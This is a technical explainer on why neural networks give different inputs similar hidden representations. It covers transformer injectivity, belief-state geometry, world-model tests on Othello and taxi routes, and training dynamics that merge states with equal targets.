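# When different inputs share hidden representations in a neural network: shared latent features and other explanations

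## What does it mean for different inputs to share a hidden representation?

A neural network turns an input into a series of vectors, which are long lists of numbers, before it produces an output. These vectors are the network's hidden representations, and inputs that look quite different often produce similar ones. For example, "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" share almost no words. But Chytas and Singh (2026) report in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* that the two questions have nearly the same representation at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta.

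Anyone who has read *The Lord of the Rings* can name the connection between the two questions, but it is harder to tell why the network gives them similar hidden states. The network may have computed something like "this concerns Tolkien's world" and stored it in both vectors. Or perhaps most short English questions about proper names have similar vectors, whether or not they concern Tolkien.

### Layers, positions and vectors

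A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, its embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B each vector has 4,096 entries. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to what is already there. The running total at a token position is the residual stream. If X stands for the vectors that enter a layer, the layer computes

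H = X + attention(X), and then output = H + MLP(H),

where the MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. (The layer also rescales the vectors before each of the two steps.) Attention is the operation that moves information between positions: it gives each position a weighted average of vectors computed from other positions and its own. The weights depend on the vectors themselves, so they change with the text.

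In a decoder-only transformer, the type behind most chatbots, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the last position depends on the whole prompt. The model also predicts the next token from the vector at that position. For these reasons, many comparisons of prompts use this last-token state.

A hidden representation belongs to a particular layer and position, so a claim that two inputs share one is incomplete unless it specifies both. The choice can matter a good deal. Both example questions end in a question mark, so the residual stream at the last position starts from the same token embedding, and all information about Gandalf or Mount Doom has to come through attention. The two inputs are therefore somewhat similar at that position even before the first layer.

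### Two measures that can disagree

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors a and b, which is the square root of the sum of (aᵢ − bᵢ)² over all entries. Cosine similarity compares the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths. It is a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), where a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

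Suppose a = (1, 1), b = (10, 10) and c = (1, −1). The Euclidean distance from a is 2 to c and about 12.7 to b, so c is the closer match. By cosine similarity, b matches a perfectly, with a score of 1, while c scores 0.

This disagreement between angle and Euclidean distance occurs in real networks. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured last-token states in Llama 3 and Qwen models and found that the vectors grow longer with depth, often sharply in the final layers. This lengthening can increase the Euclidean distance between two prompts' vectors even when the angle between them stays the same. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average vector length at each layer, the separation between the hardest-to-distinguish prompts stayed roughly level across layers.

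Cosine similarity has a different weakness, which is that it is high for every pair of inputs, even unrelated ones, if all the states in a layer have a large component in common. For example, adding (100, 0) to both a and c gives (101, 1) and (101, −1). The distance between them is still 2, but their cosine similarity rises from 0 to about 0.9998.

A similarity score means little without something to compare it to. Convergence here means that different inputs have more similar hidden representations than we would expect from their surface forms or from a stated baseline. An input's surface form is its words, length and format, as opposed to its meaning.

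### Three meanings of "latent feature"

Researchers usually explain convergence by a latent feature, a property that the input expresses but that is not part of its surface form. They use the term in at least three senses, and which sense they mean affects what one should expect to see.

One meaning is that the inputs share a latent variable, which in statistics is a hidden quantity that generated the data. Topic is one such variable. If someone decides to write about Middle-earth, that choice makes some words more likely than others. The questions about Gandalf and Mount Doom share this topic.

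A latent feature can also be the role an input plays in a task. If a network has to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, "Superb acting" and "I'd go again tomorrow" play the same role. Both indicate a favourable review, and nothing else about them matters for the answer.

Finally, the phrase can refer to a state that determines what comes next. Two chess games can reach the same position through different orders of moves, and the same continuations are then possible in both. An observer who cannot see the state directly can at best have a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible states.

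Inputs can easily match in one of these respects and differ in another. Two writers with indistinguishable styles are different generating variables with the same future. The two film reviews have the same label, but a reader would expect different sentences to follow them. The Tolkien questions share a topic, and their task role (a request for an explanation) is the same as that of countless questions about other things, but one answer has to describe a wizard and the other a volcano. A network that tracked only the topic should give them nearly the same state, while one that tracked what comes next should give them clearly different states, at least by the last layer. Chytas and Singh cite findings about belief states and task-shaped representations as support for a single phenomenon of collapse, but these are different claims, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

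### Can two prompts have exactly the same state?

In October 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that whole decoder-only transformers almost surely map different prompts to different vectors. This is true even though some parts of a transformer discard information on their own. The rescaling step, for example, gives the same result for two vectors that differ only by a constant added to every entry.

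Write r(s; θ) for the last-token state that a model with parameters θ computes for the prompt s. Draw the initial parameters at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and train for any finite number T of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. A map with this property is injective.

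The proof starts from the fact that r is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Multiplication, exponentials, the softmax that produces attention weights, and smooth activation functions such as GELU are all real-analytic, and so is any finite composition of them.

For two different prompts s and s′, the function h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖² is zero exactly when their states collide. Because h is real-analytic, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a page has no area. A single parameter setting that separates the prompts rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the prompts differ at the last position, they switch off the rest of the network, so that the last state is just the token embedding plus a vector for its position.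 If the prompts first differ earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position draws almost entirely on the position of the first mismatch. The states differ in both cases, so the parameters that make them collide have measure zero, and a random draw from a distribution with a density avoids them with probability one. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts up to a given length, and a finite union of measure-zero sets also has measure zero, so with probability one no pair collides.

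Collisions still have probability zero after each step of gradient descent. A step replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. This update is real-analytic and, outside a set of measure zero, locally invertible, so it cannot map a region with positive volume to a set with zero volume. The distribution of the parameters therefore keeps a density, which gives probability zero to the measure-zero set where collisions occur. The same argument covers training on small random batches.

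*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from the last hidden state to the model's output probabilities. So in the chess example, when two move orders lead to the same position, a transformer's predictions for them almost surely differ at least slightly, even if an ideal observer would make identical predictions.

The theorem alone doesn't establish what happens in a trained model, because its assumptions don't always hold. If two tokens have the same embedding, prompts that differ only in those tokens get the same hidden representation. More importantly, the theorem concerns exact real numbers, and computers round them. Von Strauss, who works out a layer-by-layer version of the result, notes that the argument doesn't cover clipping and low-precision updates during training, and both are common.

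Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code and compared the last-token states of about five billion pairs in tests on six language models. They found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 0.000001. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 after the last. This rise doesn't by itself mean that the model moves prompts farther apart, because the vectors also get longer. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, rebuilt 100 prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, though it needs the states at every position, not only the last.

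Rounding can make the hidden states of different inputs identical. Von Strauss found no identical states among sampled prompts at the models' normal 16-bit precision, nor after rounding the stored vectors to 8 bits. At 4 bits, which leaves about 16 possible values per entry, 1,713 pairs of states became identical in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no identical states in models with 4-bit weights, but those models kept the hidden vectors at a higher precision.

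### Similar by degree, or in some directions

The theorem guarantees a gap between any two states but puts no lower limit on its size. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, had already shown how small the gap can get. They compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token, and proved that, if the influence of position fades with distance, the two final states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference for strings of repeated 1s approached the limit of machine precision at around 50 tokens. This is compatible with the theorem, which only requires that the gap not be zero, but a model without enough numerical precision to store the gap cannot use it to tell the two sequences apart.

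*TIDE* (2026) provides a less extreme example. It tracks pairs of sentences that differ in a single token through a one-billion-parameter Llama model. For some kinds of token, especially numbers, the two hidden states stay close through nearly every layer. This is unsurprising because the inputs are almost the same, as with the repeated ones. The Gandalf pair is more interesting because its surface forms differ.

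Two states can also agree in some directions and differ in others. The vectors (3, 0) and (3, 7) are far apart, but a computation that uses only the first coordinate can't distinguish them. A state with 4,096 coordinates could represent the topic along some directions and the exact wording along the rest. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) gives some evidence that different directions have different functions. Bell computed the directions along which the states of distinct prompts differ, and separately the directions along which a small change most affects the next-token prediction. On an overlap score that equals 1 when the two patterns match, five pretrained models scored between 0.33 and 0.77. The exact values may be imprecise, because Bell estimated the sensitive directions for the larger models from only 200 samples. Still, the total distance between two states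 appears to be a poor guide to how much the model's predictions will differ.

Rounding aside, representations in these models converge only by being close under some measure or agreeing in selected directions, and they never become identical. There are five main possible causes, and several may operate at once. The network may have computed a latent feature that both inputs express. Input statistics may be enough, because "Gandalf" and "Doom" appear near many of the same words in ordinary text, so their vectors could be similar before the network computes anything about either question. The training target may reward similar states for inputs that call for similar outputs, whatever else the inputs have in common. Limited capacity may force the network to blur distinctions, as *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) argues for the deeper layers of standard transformers,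 where the vectors of similar tokens often overlap. Finally, the similarity may come from the measurement, as it did when adding (100, 0) to two perpendicular vectors made them look almost parallel.

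## Which inputs should converge if a network tracks a latent state?

If a latent feature causes convergence, we should be able to predict which inputs will converge before looking inside the network. A loose feature such as topic makes this difficult, because people can disagree about whether two prompts share one. The strictest criterion available comes from computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer has to remember about a process in order to predict it. Under this criterion, two histories belong together when they imply the same probabilities for every possible future:

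P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2).

The resulting groups are the causal states of the process. *Tools for network dynamics* credits the idea to Crutchfield and collaborators, starting with a 1989 paper by Crutchfield and Young. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) showed that causal states give the smallest representation that still allows accurate prediction. Merging two causal states makes some predictions less accurate, and splitting one adds detail without improving any prediction.

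### Belief states

An observer can calculate a belief state exactly if the source is a known hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between a fixed set of states and emits a visible token at each move. Write η(i) for the observer's probability that the source is in state i, given the tokens so far. When a new token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief:

η′(j) = Σᵢ η(i) · Pr(x, j | i) / Σₖ Σᵢ η(i) · Pr(x, k | i).

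Here Pr(x, j | i) is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. The numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways the source could have emitted x and ended in j. The denominator is the total probability of x, so dividing by it makes the new beliefs sum to 1.

Two histories with the same belief state always have the same future probabilities. But histories with the same future probabilities can have different belief states if the model of the source has redundant states. For example, if we split one state into two copies that behave identically, two observers could disagree about which copy the source is in and still expect the same future. Belief states therefore match the criterion of equal future probabilities only when the model has no redundant states.

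### A source small enough to work by hand

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source called Zero-One-Random, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three states are S0, which emits 0; S1, which emits 1; and SR, which emits either bit with equal probability. An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment gives each state a probability of 1/3.

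Suppose the observer sees a 0. It may have come from S0, with probability 1/3, in which case the source is now in S1, or it may have been the random bit, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, in which case the source is now in S0. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a belief of 1/3 for S0 and 2/3 for S1. If the next token is also 0, the source can't have been in S1, so it must have been in S0, and the observer knows after "00" that it is now in S1.

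The history "110" also leaves the source in S1. Two 1s in a row can only be the fixed 1 followed by a random bit equal to 1, so the source is in S0 after "11". The 0 then moves it to S1. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| History | Belief in (S0, S1, SR) | Chance that the next token is 1 | Next two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 10 or 11, each 1/2 |
| 110 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 10 or 11, each 1/2 |
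| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 01 with 1/2; 10 or 11, each 1/4 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 00 or 10, each 1/2 |

A network that tracks the state of this source should give "00" and "110" similar representations. It should also separate "110" from "10", even though both end in the same two tokens. A network that grouped histories by their last two tokens would do the opposite in both cases.

The histories "10" and "01" are a harder test because they give the same odds for the next token but belong in different causal states. After "01" the token after next must be 0, whereas after "10" it is more often 1. A network that represented only its next prediction would merge the two histories.

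### Do trained transformers represent belief states?

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token of such sources and compared their hidden representations with the belief states of an ideal observer. For each input, they recorded a vector of activations a and calculated the belief state b. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that bring Wa + c closest to b on average. If the fit is good, some directions in the residual stream carry the belief state.

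Their main example was Mess3, a source with three states and three tokens. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal pattern there. The regression recovered this pattern from the 64-dimensional residual stream after the last layer. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it held up when Shai and colleagues fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states across inputs as a control, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern wasn't just an artefact of fitting many dimensions to a chosen shape.

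However, results on Mess3 can't show that the network represents more than its next-token prediction, because each Mess3 belief corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities, and a linear map converts one into the other (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*).

The second source, Random-Random-XOR, does separate the two possibilities. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can reach 36 belief states, many of which imply the same odds for the next token. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of these belief states. Distances between the true belief states explained them well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), while distances between the next-token probabilities explained them much less well (R² = 0.31). The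 network represented histories like "10" and "01" differently, although it was trained only to predict the next token.

Shai and colleagues' explanation for this is that a difference irrelevant to the next token may matter for a later one, so a model that discards it will eventually predict less well. This is a plausible hypothesis for transformers but not a theorem, because attention can look up earlier tokens when they become relevant. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* and conclude that even perfect next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that the final vector at each position contains the whole belief state.

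For the Random-Random-XOR process, no single layer represented the belief states well, and the regression succeeded only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers into one vector. The last layer has to produce only the next prediction, so it can drop distinctions that don't affect it. Two histories may therefore look the same at one layer while the network as a whole still distinguishes them.

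The regression also allows histories with the same belief to have different vectors. It finds directions along which the vectors vary with the belief, and the remaining directions may record which tokens led to that belief.

These experiments used sources with three to five states and two or three tokens, and didn't establish whether the networks use the belief states to make predictions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) connects the belief geometry to attention, which it interprets as moving information within the space of possible beliefs.

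### Belief states in large language models

Balcells and colleagues ran the test on six open language models with between about two and nine billion parameters. They put 20,000 letters from an artificial source into the prompt, such as a long string of Fs, Qs and Vs, so that the model had to infer the pattern from context, without any training on the source. Its predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. Linear regression on the activations after token 15,000 recovered the belief states with a best-layer R² between 0.83 and 0.99 across 40 sources.

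An R² this high is weaker evidence that a network tracks a latent state than it seems. When Balcells and colleagues gave the models sequences in which each token depended at most on the one before, in three of the four families of sources the regression still recovered much of what it would have recovered from the full source. A large activation vector contains so much information about recent tokens that a regression can approximate many simple targets fairly well.

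The comparison with next-token probabilities is more informative. In two families, Wing and Strata, the activations predicted the belief states better than the true next-token probabilities did. The results for a third, Arch, were mixed. In Mess3, where the theory predicts no difference, there was none. At the last ten positions, Balcells and colleagues also replaced the part of the activations that encodes the belief, and the models' predictions shifted towards those that the new belief implies. They acknowledge that the next-token part of the belief could explain this shift, so it is still unclear whether the models use the rest of the belief for later predictions.

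### Othello and the board behind the moves

Board games are a useful case because we can see the state even if the model is never given it. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the discs they surround. As in chess, different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that Li and colleagues trained on 20 million game transcripts. The transcripts list only moves, such as "D3, E3", and give no information about the rules or the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the model still picks legal moves more than 99% of the time. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, can read off the state of each square if the discs are labeled as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white (*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal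 Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, 2026). Changing the activations along the probe's directions also changes the moves the model predicts.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be specific to one network.

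But even if a probe can read the board from a hidden vector, two move sequences that reach the same board may not converge. The full list of moves determines the board, so a vector can contain both the board and the order of the moves. If that order still affects what the model does, the model processes the two sequences differently even though the probe gives the same answer for both.

### Does a model treat equivalent histories alike?

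*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tests of this that use only a model's outputs. The tests apply to sources with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that for any two distinct states in the smallest such description, at least one continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. This criterion is looser than the one for causal states because it depends only on which continuations are possible, not on how probable they are.

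The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the model after one history and checked whether the model also gave every token in them a probability above 1% after the other. The pair fails if any continuation fails. The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states. It compares the continuations that the model allows after one history but not the other with those that are actually valid after only one. Precision is the share of the model's set that is correct, and recall is the share of the true set that the model's set includes.

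These tests cover several tokens because next-token accuracy can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full, but its recall on the distinction test is 0.

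They applied the tests to two versions of OthelloGPT and to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, where the state is the current intersection and the destination.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi rides, shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
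| Taxi rides, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three taxi models chose a legal next turn almost every time, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. Yet the model trained on shortest routes rarely treated two rides that had reached the same place alike, passing the compression test for only a tenth of states. The model trained on random walks had a perfect compression score when Vafa and colleagues looked one token ahead, but its score fell to 0.50 when they considered longer continuations.

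The championship Othello model scored zero on the compression test, but even an excellent predictor might fail it. In real games, the order of moves may reveal something about the players, and so about what they are likely to play next. Two histories that lead to the same board could then belong to different causal states. The model probably has a broader weakness, though, because when Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones, it completed only 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the model trained on synthetic games.

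The taxi results also depend on training. Teoh and colleagues trained a standard transformer on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, and it reached a compression score of 0.65. Adding an objective that trains the network to predict its own next hidden representation raised the score to 0.71, still well short of 1.

Output tests don't measure how similar the hidden representations are. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured this in six-layer transformers that navigated 100-node graphs. On random graphs, the average hidden-state similarity was 0.29 for paths that shared both the goal and the next position, 0.11 for paths that shared only the goal, 0.09 for paths that shared only the next position, and 0.01 for the baseline. We would expect this order from a network that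 tracks the state, because the goal and position together largely determine what comes next. But even 0.29 is low for a model that is about 97% accurate, so accurate prediction evidently doesn't require whole vectors to converge much.

### Boards with the same legal moves

A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), suggests that sequence models sometimes group histories more coarsely than the true state does. The researchers fine-tuned models on small artificial tasks that assigned each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, then checked how the models extended these labels to new games. A model that relies on the board state should give the same label to different games that reach the same board, and it should usually vary its labels between different boards.

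Training the transformer on Othello didn't improve either score. Its score for treating the same board alike was 0.70, about the same as an untrained transformer's 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Its score for distinguishing different boards fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The trained models tended to confuse boards that have the same set of legal next moves, which is like merging "10" and "01" in the Zero-One-Random example.

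The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict the near-perfect scores of the synthetic Othello model in 2024. The earlier tests concerned legal moves over long continuations. A transformer can pass them by rereading the list of moves at each step and computing what it needs for the next one. The fine-tuning experiment measured whether the board is the feature the model most readily uses for a new task. OthelloGPT may represent the board and use it to choose moves without organising all its learning around it.

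### The data source has to be known

All these tests require knowing the true state. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes the approach as specifying the process, computing the belief states exactly, and checking whether the network represents them. Even when the true state is known, comparing all futures can be impractical. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) proposes scoring a predicted chess position by how much its legal move sequences overlap with those of the true position, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length.

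For natural language, we don't know the source. One could in principle describe any body of text as the output of a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states, as Shai and colleagues note, but nobody can write that model down or compute its belief states. They also expect the space of beliefs to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could store only a compressed version. By the criterion, the questions about Gandalf and Mount Doom belong to different causal states because they call for different answers. But the criterion doesn't specify how far apart their representations should be, so we can't use it to judge whether their similarity at layer 24 is more than we should expect.

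*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) offers a partial solution. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activations, at every token, along one of eight directions. These directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned features. The active direction followed a random process on a ring of the eight directions. At each token, it stayed the same with 95% probability and otherwise moved to a neighbour. Because Jerpelea controlled this process and could compute the writing model's token probabilities, he or she could calculate the ideal belief about the active direction exactly.

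A smaller transformer trained only on the finished text learned to represent this belief with an R² of 0.49. The regression identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. However, much of this doesn't depend on learning the ring. Jerpelea trained another transformer on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven, and it reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Jerpelea attributes the difference of 0.08 to learning how the planted variable moves. The rest could come from recognising the traces each direction leaves in the recent text.

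## Why does training pull inputs together, and does that require a shared latent feature?

The causal-state criterion specifies which histories are equivalent, but it doesn't explain why training would give them similar hidden representations. The training loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it doesn't directly reward similar hidden states. But van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, argue that gradient descent can bring two hidden states together simply because their inputs require the same output. If they are right, convergence depends on shared targets, and a shared latent feature is only one reason two inputs might have the same target.

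### How equal targets bring states together

The layers of a network up to any chosen hidden layer turn an input into a hidden state, and the later layers turn that state into an output. Suppose two inputs have the same target, but the network gives the correct output only for input 1. Training can correct the error by changing what the later layers do with the state of input 2. It can also move that state towards the state of input 1, which helps because the later layers compute a continuous function, so nearby states lead to similar outputs. For the same reason, two inputs that need different outputs must have states that are some distance apart.

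van Rossem and Saxe turned this intuition into a small mathematical model. They approximated the later layers by a linear function around the midpoint of two nearby states, and assumed that the network is flexible enough for gradient descent to adjust the states and the linear function freely. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, extended the model to networks that read sequences. In this version, the squared distance between the states of two sequences ends up at

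d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²), with A = d₀² − r·s₀² and B² = r·D².

Here d₀ is the distance between the states at the start of training. The term s₀² is the squared difference in outputs divided by the squared distance between the states, which measures how strongly the outputs initially respond to a gap between the states. D² is the squared difference between the two sequences' target outputs. Both s₀² and D² are averages over the N continuations that follow the sequences in the training data. The factor r is N times the speed at which training changes the hidden states relative to the later layers.

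The states merge, meaning that d falls to zero, when

B = 0 and A < 0.

The two sequences must have the same target outputs after every continuation in the training data, and their states must start close together relative to how strongly the outputs respond to the distance between them.

The condition on A follows from the two ways training can correct an error. When the targets are equal, any difference between the outputs is an error. Training can remove it by closing the gap between the states or by reducing s² to zero, which makes the later layers insensitive to the gap. In the model, d² − r·s² keeps its initial value A throughout training. If A is negative, s² can't reach zero, so the gap has to close. If A is positive, d² can't fall below A, so the states stay apart and the later layers become insensitive to the gap.

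For example, if r = 1 and s₀² = 0.25, two states that start at a squared distance of 0.01 have A = −0.24, so they merge if their targets agree. Two states that start at a squared distance of 1 have A = 0.75, so their squared distance falls only to 0.75 even if their targets agree. If the targets of the first pair differ instead, with D² = 1, their squared distance grows from 0.01 to about 0.89.

Small initial weights shrink the differences between inputs as they pass through the network, so the hidden states start close together. With large initial weights, the states start far apart and training can fit each output separately. The final distances between them then depend mostly on the random starting point.

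van Rossem and Saxe tested this on the XOR task, in which a network sees two bits and has to report whether they differ. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have no bit in common but need the same output. In a 20-layer network with small initial weights, inputs with the same output merged, as the model predicts. A two-layer network merged only one of the two pairs, so the assumption of a flexible network makes a difference.

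In another test, the network received small images of a blob and a signal indicating whether to report the blob's horizontal or vertical position. With small initial weights, the network's states lost the position it didn't have to report. When it had to report the horizontal position, for instance, the states for blobs at different heights converged if the blobs' horizontal positions matched. With large initial weights, the states kept both positions. The images were the same in every case, so the blobs' appearance alone can't explain which states converged.

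The model describes only two inputs at a time, and van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend it to large datasets. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the distances it predicted between 100 images had a correlation of 0.70 with the actual distances. The correlation fell to 0.51 when they excluded pairs of images of the same digit. The equal-target effect therefore accounts for part of the structure in a network trained on real images, but far from all.

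### Mergers in the streaming parity task

The 2025 experiments use a task called streaming parity. A network reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and must output 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd. The sequences "0" and "11" are equivalent because both contain an even number of 1s, and adding the same bits to the end of each keeps their parities equal. A perfect solution needs only two states, one for even and one for odd.

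van Rossem and Saxe used a recurrent network, which keeps a single hidden vector and updates it after each token. Unlike a transformer, it can't look back at earlier tokens. If two sequences lead to the same vector, the network treats them identically from then on.

In one experiment, a network with 100 hidden units was trained on every sequence of up to 10 bits and learned to give correct answers for sequences of up to 10,000 bits. Two hidden vectors were counted as one state if the distance between them was below 1% of the standard deviation of the representations. At first, the network developed a separate state for each training sequence, and these states formed a tree that branched at every bit. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough of them had merged, each new bit led from one existing state to another, so the length of the sequence no longer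 mattered. The error on long sequences fell suddenly, at the same time for all lengths.

All 103,460 pairs that merged matched on every possible future output, as the condition B = 0 requires. The average distance between states kept growing during training, so the mergers weren't a by-product of the whole space shrinking.

However, many equivalent sequences stayed apart. About 1.05 million pairs of sequences with up to 10 bits have the same parity, so at most a tenth of the pairs that could have merged harmlessly did so. The theory explains some of this. For a pair with equal targets, van Rossem and Saxe reduce the merger condition to roughly

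C < N · G^(n−m),

where G is the average factor by which the initial weights shrink distances at each step and is less than 1, m is the length of the shorter sequence, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant. The right-hand side grows with m because the differences between longer sequences have gone through more shrinking steps. Short sequences such as "0" and "11" may therefore keep separate states. Some long equivalent sequences also failed to merge, and van Rossem and Saxe suggest that their states never came close enough during training for the effect to apply. The redundant states do no harm, since they lead to the same outputs.

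The same inequality implies that mergers need small initial weights and enough training data, which matches the experimental results. With large initial weights or too few training sequences, networks still fitted the training data perfectly, but they kept the tree of separate states and did no better than chance on sequences of 100 bits. When the initial weights were small enough and the training set large enough, accuracy jumped from 50% to 100%. So two networks can fit the training data equally well even if only one of them gives equivalent inputs the same representation.

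It's unclear how much of this applies to transformers. When van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on modular subtraction, they found no clear mergers in its hidden states, although its attention patterns first diverged and then merged. These counts also depend heavily on the distance threshold, since a much larger one would have counted all states as merged and a much smaller one would have counted none. Still, we expect fewer mergers in a network that can reread its input, which fits the low similarity Zhong and colleagues found between equivalent paths.

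### Words with the same role

The sequences that merged in the parity task share a latent feature, their parity, but the merger condition refers only to their targets. *Feature Collapse* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2023) helps to separate shared features from shared targets. It uses an artificial language with 1,200 food words, 400 for each of three concepts: vegetable, dairy and meat. The researchers defined each of 1,000 classes by a random sequence of 15 concepts (dairy, vegetable, meat and so on). To write a sentence for a class, they replaced each concept in the sequence with a random word of that kind. They gave the network only the words and the class number, not the concepts.

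The network looked up a 100-dimensional embedding for each word, joined the 15 embeddings into one long vector, and applied a linear function to score the classes. After training on five sentences per class, with all words equally frequent, it classified every test sentence correctly. The 400 words of each concept had nearly identical embeddings, and the three resulting clusters formed an equilateral triangle. Laurent and colleagues proved that this arrangement minimises the loss, given unlimited data and a symmetry condition on the classes. They calculated that the embeddings should have a length of 1.42, and the trained embeddings averaged 1.41.

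The words in a cluster share a role in the task, and here that role matches a concept only because the data were built that way. Each word enters the network as an arbitrary number, so nothing in the input makes "carrot" more like "potato" than like "butter". If Laurent and colleagues had moved "carrot" to the dairy list before generating the sentences, the network would have placed it with "butter", so the vegetable cluster doesn't show that the network learned what a vegetable is.

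The clusters also depended on how often each word occurred. In ordinary text, a few words are very common and most are rare, so Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/400 within each concept. Five sentences per class then contain the most common vegetable about 3,800 times and the rarest about 10 times. The network's test accuracy fell to 45%. Accuracy rose back to 100% when they added LayerNorm, a rescaling step that transformers also use.

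Frequency matters because the classification loss changes a word's embedding only when the word occurs, and each occurrence adds to the embedding in the direction that identifies its concept. Common words therefore end up with longer vectors than rare ones. Laurent and colleagues derived the relationship for the case where every possible concept sequence is a class and data are unlimited:

(λ/L) · (r/c) · (k − 1 + exp(k·c·r/(k − 1))) = μ.

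Here r is the length of a word's embedding, μ is the word's frequency within its concept, k is the number of concepts, L is the number of words in a sentence, c is the length of the classifier's weight vectors, and λ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The left-hand side increases with r, so a more frequent word must have a longer embedding. The embeddings of "potato" and a rare vegetable then point the same way but differ in length, so they have converged by cosine similarity but not by Euclidean distance.

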